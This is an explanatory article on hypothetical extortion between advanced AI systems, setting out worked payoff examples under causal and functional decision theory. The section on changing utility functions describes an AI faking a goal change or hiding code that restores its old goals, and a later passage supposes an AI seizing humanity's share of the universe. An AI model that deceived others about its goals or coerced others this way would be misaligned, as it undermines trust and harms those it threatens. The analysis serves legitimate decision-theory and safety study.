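# Extortion between advanced AI systems of separate origin

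## The scenario, the terms and a worked example

Extortion between advanced AI systems is a hypothetical problem in decision theory and game theory. Two highly capable systems meet, and one threatens a war that would ruin both unless the other hands over resources. Their makers are unconnected, and usually come from different civilisations, so the systems share no goals, history or code. Nobody has built such systems. The problem has no agreed answer, because each side's best move depends on how the other makes decisions. The threat is worth making only if the target would give in, which makes sense for the target only if the threat would otherwise be carried out.

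In a concrete version of the scenario, two civilisations around distant stars each build an AI system, and each system comes to control the resources of its region. Neither system values what the other wants. No court or stronger power stands above them, so each can enforce a promise or punish an attack only by its own means. Each has weapons the other cannot stop. One system then sends a message demanding part of what the other holds and threatening, if refused, to start a war that would wreck them both. The system making the demand is the threatener, and the system that must yield or refuse is the target.

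### Where the scenario comes from

The scenario developed on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. In August 2009, contributors working on a new decision theory discussed an opponent that commits itself to destroying the universe, itself included, unless it receives a ransom. One proposal was to refuse and die with the opponent, while staying open to any mutually profitable trade. The contributors did not claim to have a finished theory that implied this answer.

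A short story posted there in 2011, "The Aliens have Landed!", treats the problem as comedy. A force of 2,376 small black spheres tortures a trillion simulated copies of human minds and demands that humanity march all its citizens into death camps. An aide adds up the suffering on both sides and urges surrender. His general fires him and goes back to bed. One reply was that the story omits the deciding fact, which is whether humanity would have received the ultimatum at all if it had been certain to refuse.

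In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, two superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, negotiate before they meet. A newly built system called 9-tsiak reasons that in a universe 12.8 billion years old it is almost certainly not the first of its kind, and that any older system could crush it. It could not win a war, but over thousands of years it could build weapons that leave whole regions of space useless. It therefore simulates the older rival it fears and tells the simulation that it will destroy what the rival values unless it gets a considerable area of space for its own values. The simulated elder replies that it also had to assume, when it was new, that something older existed. Both therefore do better under a standing agreement that when two systems meet, they either adopt an average of their values (a "values handshake" in the story) or divide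 the territory.

Luke Perrin argued in a comment beneath the story that much depends on how much each side can destroy. A threat of mutually destructive war assumes that attacking takes few resources. If the weaker system can therefore burn its own stars and wreck 99% of its rival's, Perrin expected the two to split everything evenly, with the stronger side handing over resources to the weaker. If the weaker system can burn only its own stars, the stronger one can probably extort something from it. If neither can destroy resources quickly, the weaker system can only enjoy what it has until the stronger one comes to take it.

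*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "threats and extortion" among the dangers of being able to make binding promises, because that ability also makes threats believable. Its examples are nearer to the present than a war between civilisations. Ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee the return of the victim's data after payment, and coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if actors can attach believable threats to complicated demands. An AI system might also extort another AI system that acts for a person or firm, for instance by hacking it to limit its resources. In most of these cases, laws, human overseers and a shared technical background would still have some influence, whereas the two-civilisation scenario has none of these and consists only of the decision problem.

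### Terms

Extortion means demanding resources by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause if the target could not respond to the threat. If the target could not receive messages, for example, an extortionist would gain nothing by attacking, because war would use up its resources and the target could not meet a demand it never received. A system that expected to gain from the war itself would attack anyway, so any message it sent beforehand would be a warning, or perhaps an offer of terms, rather than extortion.

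Harm and gain are measured against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the term "default option", and one definition it suggests is whatever an agent would have done had it simply pursued its own ends. This can be hard to determine in a given case. Trade is an exchange that leaves both parties better off than the baseline. Deterrence is a threat of harm meant to stop another party from doing damage. Retaliation is harm done in answer to an uncooperative or hostile act. If the target in the scenario hits back after an attack, that is retaliation, and if it announces beforehand that it would, that is deterrence. Neither is extortion, although both may involve the same weapons that an extortionist would use.

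A commitment is a change to oneself or one's situation that fixes a later action, regardless of what one prefers when the time comes. Hammond and colleagues say an actor has committed itself when reversing course has become impossible or would carry a significant penalty. Their Cold War example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to deter attack by guaranteeing a nuclear launch even if the country's leadership was out of action. Because it was meant to guarantee a launch, there would have been little chance to call one off once something had triggered the system. Software might be able to commit itself more easily than people can. For example, an AI system could promise to erase a secret and then do so, whereas people cannot forget at will.

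A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out after a refusal. Credibility is hard to achieve in the scenario because, once the target has refused, war would do the threatener great harm and gain it nothing. A threatener that reconsiders at that point will back down, and a target that foresees this will refuse.

### Two ways of deciding

Parfit's hitchhiker is a standard philosophical case of this kind of difficulty. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver stops and offers a lift into town for $100, which the traveller can pay only on arrival. Both are entirely selfish, and the driver is extremely good at telling from someone's face whether they mean what they say. Will the traveller get the lift?

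Whether the driver helps depends on what the traveller would do in town. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects from that point on. By the time the traveller reaches town, the rescue has already happened and paying would only lose them $100, so a traveller who follows CDT would keep the money. Such a traveller would gladly pay $100 to live but cannot honestly promise to. The driver can see this in the desert and drives off.

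An agent that follows a policy-based decision theory (also called a logical decision theory) reaches a different conclusion. It chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The driver makes such a prediction by reading the traveller's face. If the output is "pay", the driver foresees payment and the traveller lives but loses $100, whereas if the output is "keep the money", the traveller dies. A policy-based traveller therefore pays in town, even though the payment can no longer bring about anything good.

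*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) described an early member of this family. That theory represents the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with other such processes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a later member, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017. Some theories in the family are also updateless, meaning that the agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. An updateless traveller who has arrived safely in town does not treat that as a reason to reconsider.

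Carrying out a threat is like paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. When the moment comes, doing it only leaves the agent worse off, and it can be worthwhile only because somebody predicted it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* draws this parallel and concludes that a pure CDT agent might be unable to bind itself to carrying out a threat, in which case its targets could ignore the threat. The same objection comes up in Alexander's story. The elder system threatens to destroy any superintelligence that has not bound itself to spare the civilisation destined to create the elder, even if the elder never comes to exist. 9-tsiak answers that once the elder exists, its creation is no longer in danger, so it has no incentive to carry out the threat. The elder cites Parfit's hitchhiker in reply and says it will act as if its choice could determine whether it ever came into existence.

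A target that refuses a credible threat likewise chooses the option that is worse for it at that moment, but it might still gain from being the kind of system that refuses. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) treat blackmail this way.

If an AI system can rewrite itself, how it decides on the day of the meeting can differ from how its makers first built it to decide. Yudkowsky argued that a causal decision-maker, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. In the hitchhiker case, a CDT traveller who could alter their own mind so as to pay later, in a way the driver could see, would do so because the alteration causes the rescue. An AI system that starts out following CDT might likewise alter itself so that it will carry out its threats.

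### The two-system example

Suppose each system holds 100 units of resources. The threatener demands 30, and a war would cost each side 60.

| Outcome | Threatener holds | Target holds |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 100 |
| Threat, and the target yields | 130 | 70 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and war follows | 40 | 40 |

If the target yields, some of its resources go to the threatener and the total stays at 200 units. War destroys 120 units and leaves 80. Both sides would rather see the target yield than fight a war, but the target would most prefer not to be threatened at all.

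Whether the threatener should make its demand depends on the yield probability, p, which is the chance that the target hands over the resources when threatened. With probability p the threatener gains 30 over the baseline. With probability 1 − p it loses 60. Threatening pays only if

30p > 60(1 − p),

which gives 90p > 60, and so p > 2/3. At a yield probability of 0.9 the threat is worth 21 units on average to the threatener (27 − 6). At 0.5 it costs the threatener 15 units on average, and the threatener would do better to leave the target alone.

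The general form is just as short. If d is the demand and c is what war costs the threatener, threatening pays only if pd > (1 − p)c, or

p > c/(d + c).

The more war would cost the threatener, the surer it has to be that the target will yield. If war cost it only 10 units, it could go ahead if the probability of the target yielding were above 1/4. If war cost it everything it has, that probability would have to be above 100/130, or about 0.77. A larger demand also lowers the threshold. A demand of 60 would lower it to 1/2, but the target would then lose as much by paying as by fighting and have no reason to pay. So when war costs both sides the same, the threshold stays above 1/2 for any demand the target would rather pay than fight.

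*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a contrasting case, where the threat does little damage to the one who makes it. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula above, she needs a yield probability of only 1/3. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat then costs Alice $2,500, and her threshold rises to 5/7, slightly above the 2/3 of the two-system example. Bob doesn't have to press his button to have this effect, as long as Alice believes he would.

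The essay also gives three rough conditions under which extortion works well: the threatener has much to gain compared with what it can lose, the target has little to gain by refusing compared with what it can lose, and the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener. Alice's original threat meets all three comfortably. She stands to gain $1,000 against a loss of $500. Bob either saves $1,000 by refusing or loses a further $9,000, and the damage to him is twenty times the damage to her. The two-system example does badly on each condition. The threatener risks 60 to gain 30, the target either saves 30 by refusing or loses a further 30, and the war hurts both equally. The threat of a mutually destructive war is therefore a poor means of extortion, though still usable against a target that is likely enough to yield.

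Among other simplifications, the example treats every unit as worth the same to the system that holds it. A reader of Alexander's story pointed out that a system with such linear preferences would take a 50.001% chance of the whole universe over a guaranteed half of it, whereas one with diminishing returns has far more reason to negotiate. If the threatener valued the logarithm of its holdings, a common way to model diminishing returns, its threshold in the example would rise from 0.67 to about 0.78.

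The example also has only one demand and no audience. In practice, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, a target that gives in can lose much more than the sum demanded, because giving in encourages others to make threats. Even without an audience, the same threatener could come back and demand another 30.

Finally, the formula assumes that war always follows refusal, so the 2/3 threshold for p applies only to threats that the threatener would carry out. A threatener that could back down could also bluff. On these numbers, a failed bluff would leave it no worse off than making no threat, so the threshold would disappear. But a target that saw through the bluff would have no reason to give in.

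The arithmetic takes p as given, but most of the disagreement over who would extort whom is about what determines p. On one view, p is high whenever the threat is credible and the target follows CDT, because giving in leaves the target with 70 units instead of 40. Others hold that if the threatener can predict that a policy-based target will refuse, p is near zero and the threat is never made. Some reply that the threatener can commit itself before the target does, so that refusing no longer prevents a war. A more optimistic view is that capable systems would agree on a division rather than lose 120 units to a war. There is also a proposal to make carried-out threats harmless, for instance by giving the target a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something whose loss does not hurt the target's makers.

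## Why a credible threat works on a causal reasoner

Suppose the target in the two-system example follows causal decision theory (CDT), and the threatener has made war certain if the target refuses. The target can hand over 30 units and keep 70, or refuse and end up with 40. Nothing it does now can undo the demand, so it yields. A threatener that knows this can put the probability that the target yields close to 1, well above the 2/3 the threatener needs.

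A threat can be credible enough to work without being certain. If the target puts the chance of war after a refusal at q, it expects to lose 60q units by refusing and 30 by giving in. A causal reasoner therefore gives in whenever q is above 1/2. If the demand were only 10 units, it would give in whenever q was above 1/6.

Once the message has arrived, the case for paying is strong. Refusing would lose the target 30 more units than paying and gain it nothing in this meeting, so anyone who cared only about the target's holdings would advise it to pay. CDT also counts any other benefits that refusing would cause, such as fewer later threats. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has defended paying on much the same grounds.

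### The empty threat

If the target refuses, the threatener keeps 100 units by backing down and 40 by fighting, so a threatener that follows CDT backs down. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) described the distinctive feature of such threats as the threatener's lack of any incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it. The threatener does have an incentive to bind itself to carry them out, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

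A Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, can rest on an empty threat. In the two-system example, one such equilibrium is for the threatener to plan "demand, and fight after a refusal" and for the target to plan "yield". Given the threatener's plan, yielding leaves the target 70 instead of 40. Given the target's plan, the threatener gets 130 and never has to fight. Subgame perfection, a stricter test that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, rules out empty threats by requiring each plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. The threatener's plan fails this test because, after a refusal, backing down would be better for it than fighting. If the players reason back from that point, the target refuses and the demand gains nothing.

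*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains that earlier game theorists reduced a game played over time to a single round in which everyone picks a complete plan at once. This tended to obscure whether a player would still want to follow the plan later. Selten credited Schelling with raising the question of how people commit themselves to threats and promises.

So two causal reasoners that understand each other and cannot bind themselves will not extort each other, at least if peace returns once the threatener backs down. Myerson gives an example where aggression can sustain itself. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive, and get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 40 and the other gets nothing. Each does best by matching what it expects from the other, so a threat to turn aggressive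 can be credible if both expect aggression to follow a refusal. Two heavily armed systems might be in this position if whoever strikes second loses nearly everything. But they would need to share an expectation of what follows a refusal, and strangers from separate civilisations may not.

### Binding oneself

Otherwise the threatener needs a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it fight after a refusal or makes backing down worse than fighting. In Schelling's example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. He can now truthfully tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit. In the two-system example, the threatener would have to lose more than 60 units by backing down, because fighting leaves it 60 units worse off than peace. No bank or court is available to hold the stake, so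 the threatener might, for instance, wire up its own resources to explode unless it attacks.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it doesn't follow through, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, whether or not it is. People may have some of this last ability by nature. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model anger that depends on what people expected of each other, and conclude from a laboratory experiment that threats can create credible commitments through such anger. A purely causal reasoner with no taste for revenge would have to build in a substitute for it.

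Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way. The device must also keep working after the target refuses. At that point, each system in the example would save 60 units by disabling it, so both would try to. Schelling noted a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from it.

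The target can bind itself too. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it useless to threaten the staff. A system that had made itself unable to transfer its resources would likewise have nothing to give an extortionist. The target must do this before the threatener commits itself. If it does so afterwards, it only removes its option of keeping 70 units and is left with 40. If both sides bind themselves at the same time, war follows.

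### Reputation

A causal reasoner can also have reasons to refuse, or to carry out a threat, that lie outside the current encounter. Suppose a single refusal would deter all later threateners. In the two-system example, refusing leaves the target 30 units worse off than paying, but each further demand it prevents saves 30. Refusing is therefore better if yielding would invite more than one further demand. For the threatener, fighting is 60 units worse than backing down, and each later victim that yields brings in 30, so fighting is worthwhile only if it secures more than two later payments that the threatener would otherwise have missed.

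Declaring a policy of refusal doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms for kidnapped citizens, but only the United States and the United Kingdom stick to it.

Reputation runs into a further difficulty when the players are known to be perfectly rational and the number of encounters is fixed. The standard case is Selten's chain-store paradox, in which a chain store has branches in 20 markets and faces a possible competitor in each, in turn. If a competitor enters, the store can fight, at a loss to both, or accommodate it. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why fighting the first few entrants would not deter the rest, even though it looks sensible. In the last market, the store has nobody left to deter, so it accommodates an entrant regardless of what happened before.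 Since everyone knows this, a fight in the nineteenth market would deter nobody in the twentieth, and the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

A causal target facing a known series of threateners is in the same position as the store. Suppose there are three, each demanding 30 and already committed to a war in which the target would lose 60 if it refuses. The target will pay the last one, because no later threatener is left to deter. The last threatener will therefore come whatever the target did earlier, so the target has no reason to resist the second, or the first. It pays 90 in all, although it would have lost only 60 in a single war that scared off the other two.

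The paradox goes away if competitors think the store might be one that always fights. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and a companion article by Milgrom and Roberts showed that an ordinary store can then gain by fighting early entrants to maintain that belief. An endless series of encounters would also help, since there would be no last one to reason back from. Neither solution is available to two systems that meet only once, with nobody watching.

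Schelling's idea of dividing a threat into small steps also depends on reputation. He suggested that a threatener could carry out the first few small punishments as a "lesson", making the rest more believable. But if the target knows how many steps there are and that the threatener is a causal reasoner, it can apply the chain-store argument. The threatener would gain nothing from the last punishment, so it would not carry it out, and carrying out the earlier ones would therefore not make the later ones more believable.

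### Payoffs and counterthreats

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* quantifies the three conditions for extortion that the related essay states in words. Each condition is a ratio with a rough threshold, and according to the essay, extortion should work well only if all three are favourable. The table applies the ratios to Alice's threat to destroy everything Bob owns, to the same threat when Bob is sure to retaliate, and to the two-system example.

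| Ratio | Favours extortion if | Alice's threat | With Bob's counterthreat | Two-system example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's possible gain to its possible loss | above 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Target's cost of paying to the extra cost of refusing | below 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Harm to the target to harm to the threatener | above 1 | 20 | 4.4 | 1 |

If the first ratio is above 1, the threat is worth making even when the target probably won't yield. If the second ratio is below 1, the target does better to yield even when the threat probably isn't real. The two-system example narrowly misses the second and third thresholds.

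The third condition is the least convincing. Schelling pointed out that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. A driver who threatens to smash an old car with his new one may succeed if the other driver believes him. The condition is also redundant if the first one holds, because if the demand is larger than the threatener's loss but smaller than the harm to the target, the harm must be larger than the loss.

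Bob's counterthreat works only by raising Alice's costs, which cuts her ratio of gain to loss to a fifth of what it was. But it gives Bob slightly more reason to pay, since refusing could now cost him $11,000 instead of $10,000. The essay's real-world example is the Cold War, when it would have made little sense for either side to demand money under threat of a nuclear strike, because the other could strike back.

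In the two-system example, suppose the threatener would lose only 10 units by starting the war and another 50 if the target retaliated. Without retaliation, the threatener needs the target to yield with a probability above 1/4. If it expects retaliation, that probability must be above 2/3. But a causal target's threat to retaliate may not be credible either. Once Alice has pressed her button, pressing Bob's would cost him $1,000 and recover nothing. If Bob is a causal reasoner with no commitment device and no later encounters to consider, his counterthreat is no more credible than a demand made without commitment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that retaliation is psychologically easier to commit to than extortion, but that may not help a system without human psychology.

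The target can also make itself less profitable to extort. The *Heuristics* essay suggests building up resources that an extortionist can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice could erase it from his memory, she could still hurt him, but he would have nothing she wanted.

### Changing what the system wants

An AI system that can edit its own goals has a commitment device that people mostly lack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, examine this for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like ability. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the system wants them. A system might add a large penalty to its utility function for failing to carry out its threats, or for giving in to blackmail. According to the paper, three conditions hold in most cases where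 such a change makes sense: the system expects to do better by its old utility function by adopting the new one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

In the two-system example, the threatener would need to add a penalty of more than 60 for backing down before it preferred war. The target would need a penalty of more than 30 for yielding before it preferred war to paying, so it can make itself unyielding with a smaller change. If the threatener can see that change before it commits itself, it leaves the target alone, and the target keeps 100 by its original measure without incurring the penalty.

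But the other side has to believe in the change. A system would do even better if it could fake one, or hide code that later restored its old goals, so Miller and colleagues expect others to look for evidence that is difficult to fake. They also argue that editable goals make reputation a weaker reason to keep promises, because a system that broke one could afterwards rewrite itself to be trustworthy.

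A target would also have to specify what it was refusing. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is not blackmailing anyone, but that it is hard to state a clear rule separating ordinary trades from blackmail. A system that penalised itself for every concession might refuse trades that would benefit it as well as threats, including payments to win an ally.

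### Son-of-CDT

A CDT system could rewrite its whole way of making decisions instead of patching itself against one kind of threat. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give an example of what it would choose. A CDT agent will face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If its first chance comes after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged and defects, because changing itself would no longer cause the copy to change.

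A CDT agent that rewrites itself will generally make itself follow whatever plan has the best causal effects as judged at the time of the rewrite. The resulting system is usually called "Son-of-CDT". It can do well against predictions that other agents make by examining it after the rewrite, because the rewrite helps cause those predictions. It treats predictions based on information from before the rewrite as something it cannot affect.

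Suppose a CDT target expects a threatener to inspect its code next year and to commit to a threat only if it finds that the target would yield. The target would change its code now so that it refuses, and the threatener would see this and not commit. If the threatener instead copied the target's original code last year and plans to predict its behaviour from that copy, CDT gives the target no reason to change.

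### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to show how costly this gap could be. An honest AI researcher threatens an AI system that has become rich, and can predict what such a system will do from its source code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. Once the virus is released, only the payment can stop it, so releasing it commits the researcher to the threat. But the researcher is risk-averse and will release it only if confident that the system will pay.

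The researcher has the target's original source code. The target knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides about the virus. The researcher knows that too, and has to predict from the original code whether the target will rewrite itself to refuse.

A CDT target will not make itself refuse, even though the researcher would foresee this change from studying the original code and never release the virus. The target regards the copy that the researcher is studying as causally separate, so it takes the copy's behaviour as fixed and considers two possibilities. If the copy would make itself refuse, the researcher won't release the virus whatever the target does, so the change gains nothing. If the copy would not, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a target that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The target therefore leaves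 itself as it is, the researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the target pays.

Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT target would pay up to $49 million to prevent the change if it were certain that its copy would leave itself unchanged. Including the payment to the researcher, it would then lose $149 million, which is still less than $150 million. In the two-system example, a CDT target in the same position would give up almost 30 units to avoid becoming a system that refuses.

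An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help the target, even if it came before the researcher obtained the original code. That code already existed when the target made its first decision, so nothing the target does can cause it to be different. Choosing a policy before seeing whether the virus has arrived would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein find that this solves ordinary blackmail, where the researcher examines the target's current code, but not Retro Blackmail, because the target would still treat the researcher's copy as separate from itself.

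The case assumes a very capable threatener. The researcher has the target's original code and predicts from it without error, but a system from another civilisation might have to infer how the target began, using only what it could observe. A target that could hide its origins would be much less vulnerable to extortion.

The target's makers are in a better position than the target because they choose its original code. Soares and Fallenstein point out that although CDT recommends paying a blackmailer, it also recommends building agents that refuse to pay. Makers who reason causally, and who expect others to study what they build, would therefore have a reason not to build a causal reasoner.

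## Why a target known to refuse may never be threatened

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out FDT, a policy-based theory that makers could consider as an alternative to causal reasoning. A target that follows FDT refuses many threats that a causal reasoner would give in to. If the threatener can foresee the refusal, it gains nothing by making the threat, so the target may never have to refuse.

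*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a philosophy journal, presents the theory and a case in which the best action is causally dominated, meaning that another action would have better effects whatever the facts turned out to be. Refusing a demand backed by certain war looks just as bad to a causal reasoner.

### Decisions as outputs

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If two working calculators are given 6288 + 1048, both show 7336. Neither affects the other, but both outputs depend on the same sum. Similarly, a predictor that accurately simulates an agent or reasons through the agent's decision is working out what the agent's decision function returns, so the prediction and the choice both depend on that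 function.

The predictor and the agent don't need a shared history for the predictor to foresee a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares note that someone who found two calculators doing the same arithmetic on different sides of the universe might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently.

An FDT agent compares its options by supposing that its decision function returned each one in turn. In each supposed case, it changes everything that depends on the function, including other agents' predictions, and holds the rest fixed.

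### Mechanical blackmail

The clearest application to threats is a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target, and has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will stop only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The program also sends the target a letter explaining all this.

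The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself. She risks a million dollars to gain a thousand, so by the formula p > c/(d + c) she would need to be more than 99.9% sure of payment. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she can predict the target perfectly. She runs the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares work out what a target that receives the letter would do under CDT, FDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), which tells an agent to choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.

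| Theory | What it supposes when it considers each option | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The target's act changes, and the program is running either way | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| EDT | The target learns that it has acted this way after getting the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| FDT | The function's output for "letter received" changes, and the blackmailer's prediction changes with it | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

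Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both take the letter as given, so an agent using either one compares a small loss from paying with a ruinous loss from refusing. The blackmailer follows this reasoning, predicts that the agent will pay, and runs the program.

An FDT agent chooses what its decision function should return for the input "letter received". If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and run the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she will have predicted that too, so she never runs the program and no letter arrives. The second outcome is better for the agent, so its function returns "refuse", and the blackmailer, who foresees this, leaves it alone.

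Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a target already holding the blackmail letter can still sensibly suppose that, if it refused, no letter would have come. In their view, an agent has to imagine something contrary to fact whenever it considers an option it won't take. A CDT agent does this too, because when it considers refusing, it imagines that a blackmailer who never makes mistakes has just made one. They think an agent does better to imagine the prediction changing along with its choice.

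The argument can hold even when the blackmailer's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs the target $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so an FDT target refuses even after it has received the letter and knows the blackmailer was wrong. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so an FDT target would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% for this case, but that is probably a slip, since the average cost would be only $110.) In the two-system example, war costs the target twice as much as the demand, so refusing is the better policy as long as the threatener mistakes a refuser for a yielder less than half the time.

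Targets that follow CDT or EDT would pay to bind themselves to refuse, if they could do it before the blackmailer made her prediction. An FDT target doesn't need to, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher predicts the target's behavior from its original code, so CDT gives the target no reason to change itself. FDT can handle this case if the original code already followed it, because the prediction then depends on the same function as the target's choice, however old the code is.

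Yudkowsky and Soares use a different case, XOR blackmail, to show why EDT is not a safe alternative. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor sends a letter only if either the house is sound and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and the homeowner will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because the payment has no effect on the termites. The letter contains no threat, but anyone who could predict an EDT agent well enough could take its money this way.

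### Four pairings

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give their blackmailer a decision theory. In the two-system example, each side uses either CDT or FDT, so there are four pairings. The table extends Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning to each pairing and lists the assumptions about prediction and commitment that each result requires. The last column gives the threatener's outcome first, then the target's.

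| Threatener | Target | Prediction and commitment | Result | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | The threatener knows that the target follows CDT, and makes war certain after a refusal before sending its demand | Threat, and the target yields | 130 and 70 |
| CDT | FDT | The threatener could bind itself in the same way, but first predicts correctly what the target would do | No threat | 100 and 100 |
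| FDT | CDT | Neither side has a commitment device, and each predicts the other correctly | Threat, and the target yields | 130 and 70 |
| FDT | FDT | Neither side has a commitment device, each predicts the other correctly, and the threatener makes a demand only if it predicts that the target will yield | No threat | 100 and 100 |

Under these assumptions, the target's decision theory determines whether extortion happens. The threatener's theory affects only whether it needs a commitment device. A CDT threatener without one can make only an empty threat, and if the target knows this, the first pairing also ends at 100 each.

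An FDT threatener does not need a device because the target predicts what it would do after a refusal. If its function returned "back down", the target would refuse and the threatener would stay at 100. If the function returns "fight", a CDT target foresees war and yields, which gives the threatener 130. A CDT target could still escape by committing early enough to refuse.

The result for two FDT systems is the least certain of the four. It follows only if the threatener decides whether to make a demand based on how it predicts the target will respond. A threatener that makes threats regardless of its prediction would not be deterred by a target known to refuse.

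### Why such systems are not kind

FDT agents maximise whatever they value, and they cooperate only when doing so makes the other side cooperate too. Some people expect them to be friendly to one another, and perhaps to everyone else, because they cooperate with copies of themselves and keep promises that a causal reasoner would break. Soares calls this expectation a misunderstanding in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.

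His simplest illustration is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock "cooperates" whatever the other player does, so an FDT agent defects and takes the larger payoff. A target that yields to every credible threat is much like the rock. An FDT agent that expects the target to yield gains 30 units by threatening it and nothing by leaving it alone, so the agent makes the threat.

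Soares allows an exception, which depends on whom else the agent expects to meet. Suppose 10% of its opponents are such rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. An FDT agent would then cooperate with rocks too, to win the others' cooperation. A threatener might spare an easy target for a similar reason. Suppose it expected to meet nine trading partners for every such target, and all nine would deal only with systems that left the target alone. Restraint would then be worthwhile if each deal brought it more than 30/9, or about 3.3 units.

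Soares doubts that anyone can count on such partners. He considers an AI system that wants only paperclips and could take humanity's share of the universe, and thinks minds elsewhere are unlikely to punish it enough to outweigh so large a gain. He advises anyone in the rock's position to stop behaving like a rock, which for a target in the two-system example means making its response depend on what the threatener does.

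### Yielding just too rarely to be worth threatening

The drawback of flat refusal is that if a threat comes anyway, by mistake or because the threatener threatens regardless, the target ends up in a war and keeps 40 units. Yudkowsky has proposed a less rigid policy for the Ultimatum game, in which one player suggests how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

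Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder considers $5 each fair. A responder that accepts anything above zero invites offers of $1, while one that rejects everything below $5 gets nothing from a proposer who thinks a smaller share is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better by offering a fair split. If the proposer wants to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. If the proposer wants to keep $9, that probability drops to slightly below 5/9. The responder still gets something on average from these unfair offers.

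In the case of a threat, the benchmark is what the threatener would have had without making one. The threatener in the two-system example needs a yield probability above 2/3. Suppose the target lets a random device decide, so that it yields with a probability of 0.65. On average, the two sides then hold

threatener: 0.65 × 130 + 0.35 × 40 = 98.5

target: 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 40 = 59.5

The threatener would keep 100 units by staying quiet, so it has no reason to make a demand. If it makes one anyway, the target keeps 59.5 units on average, compared with 40 if it refused outright, but war still follows 35% of the time.

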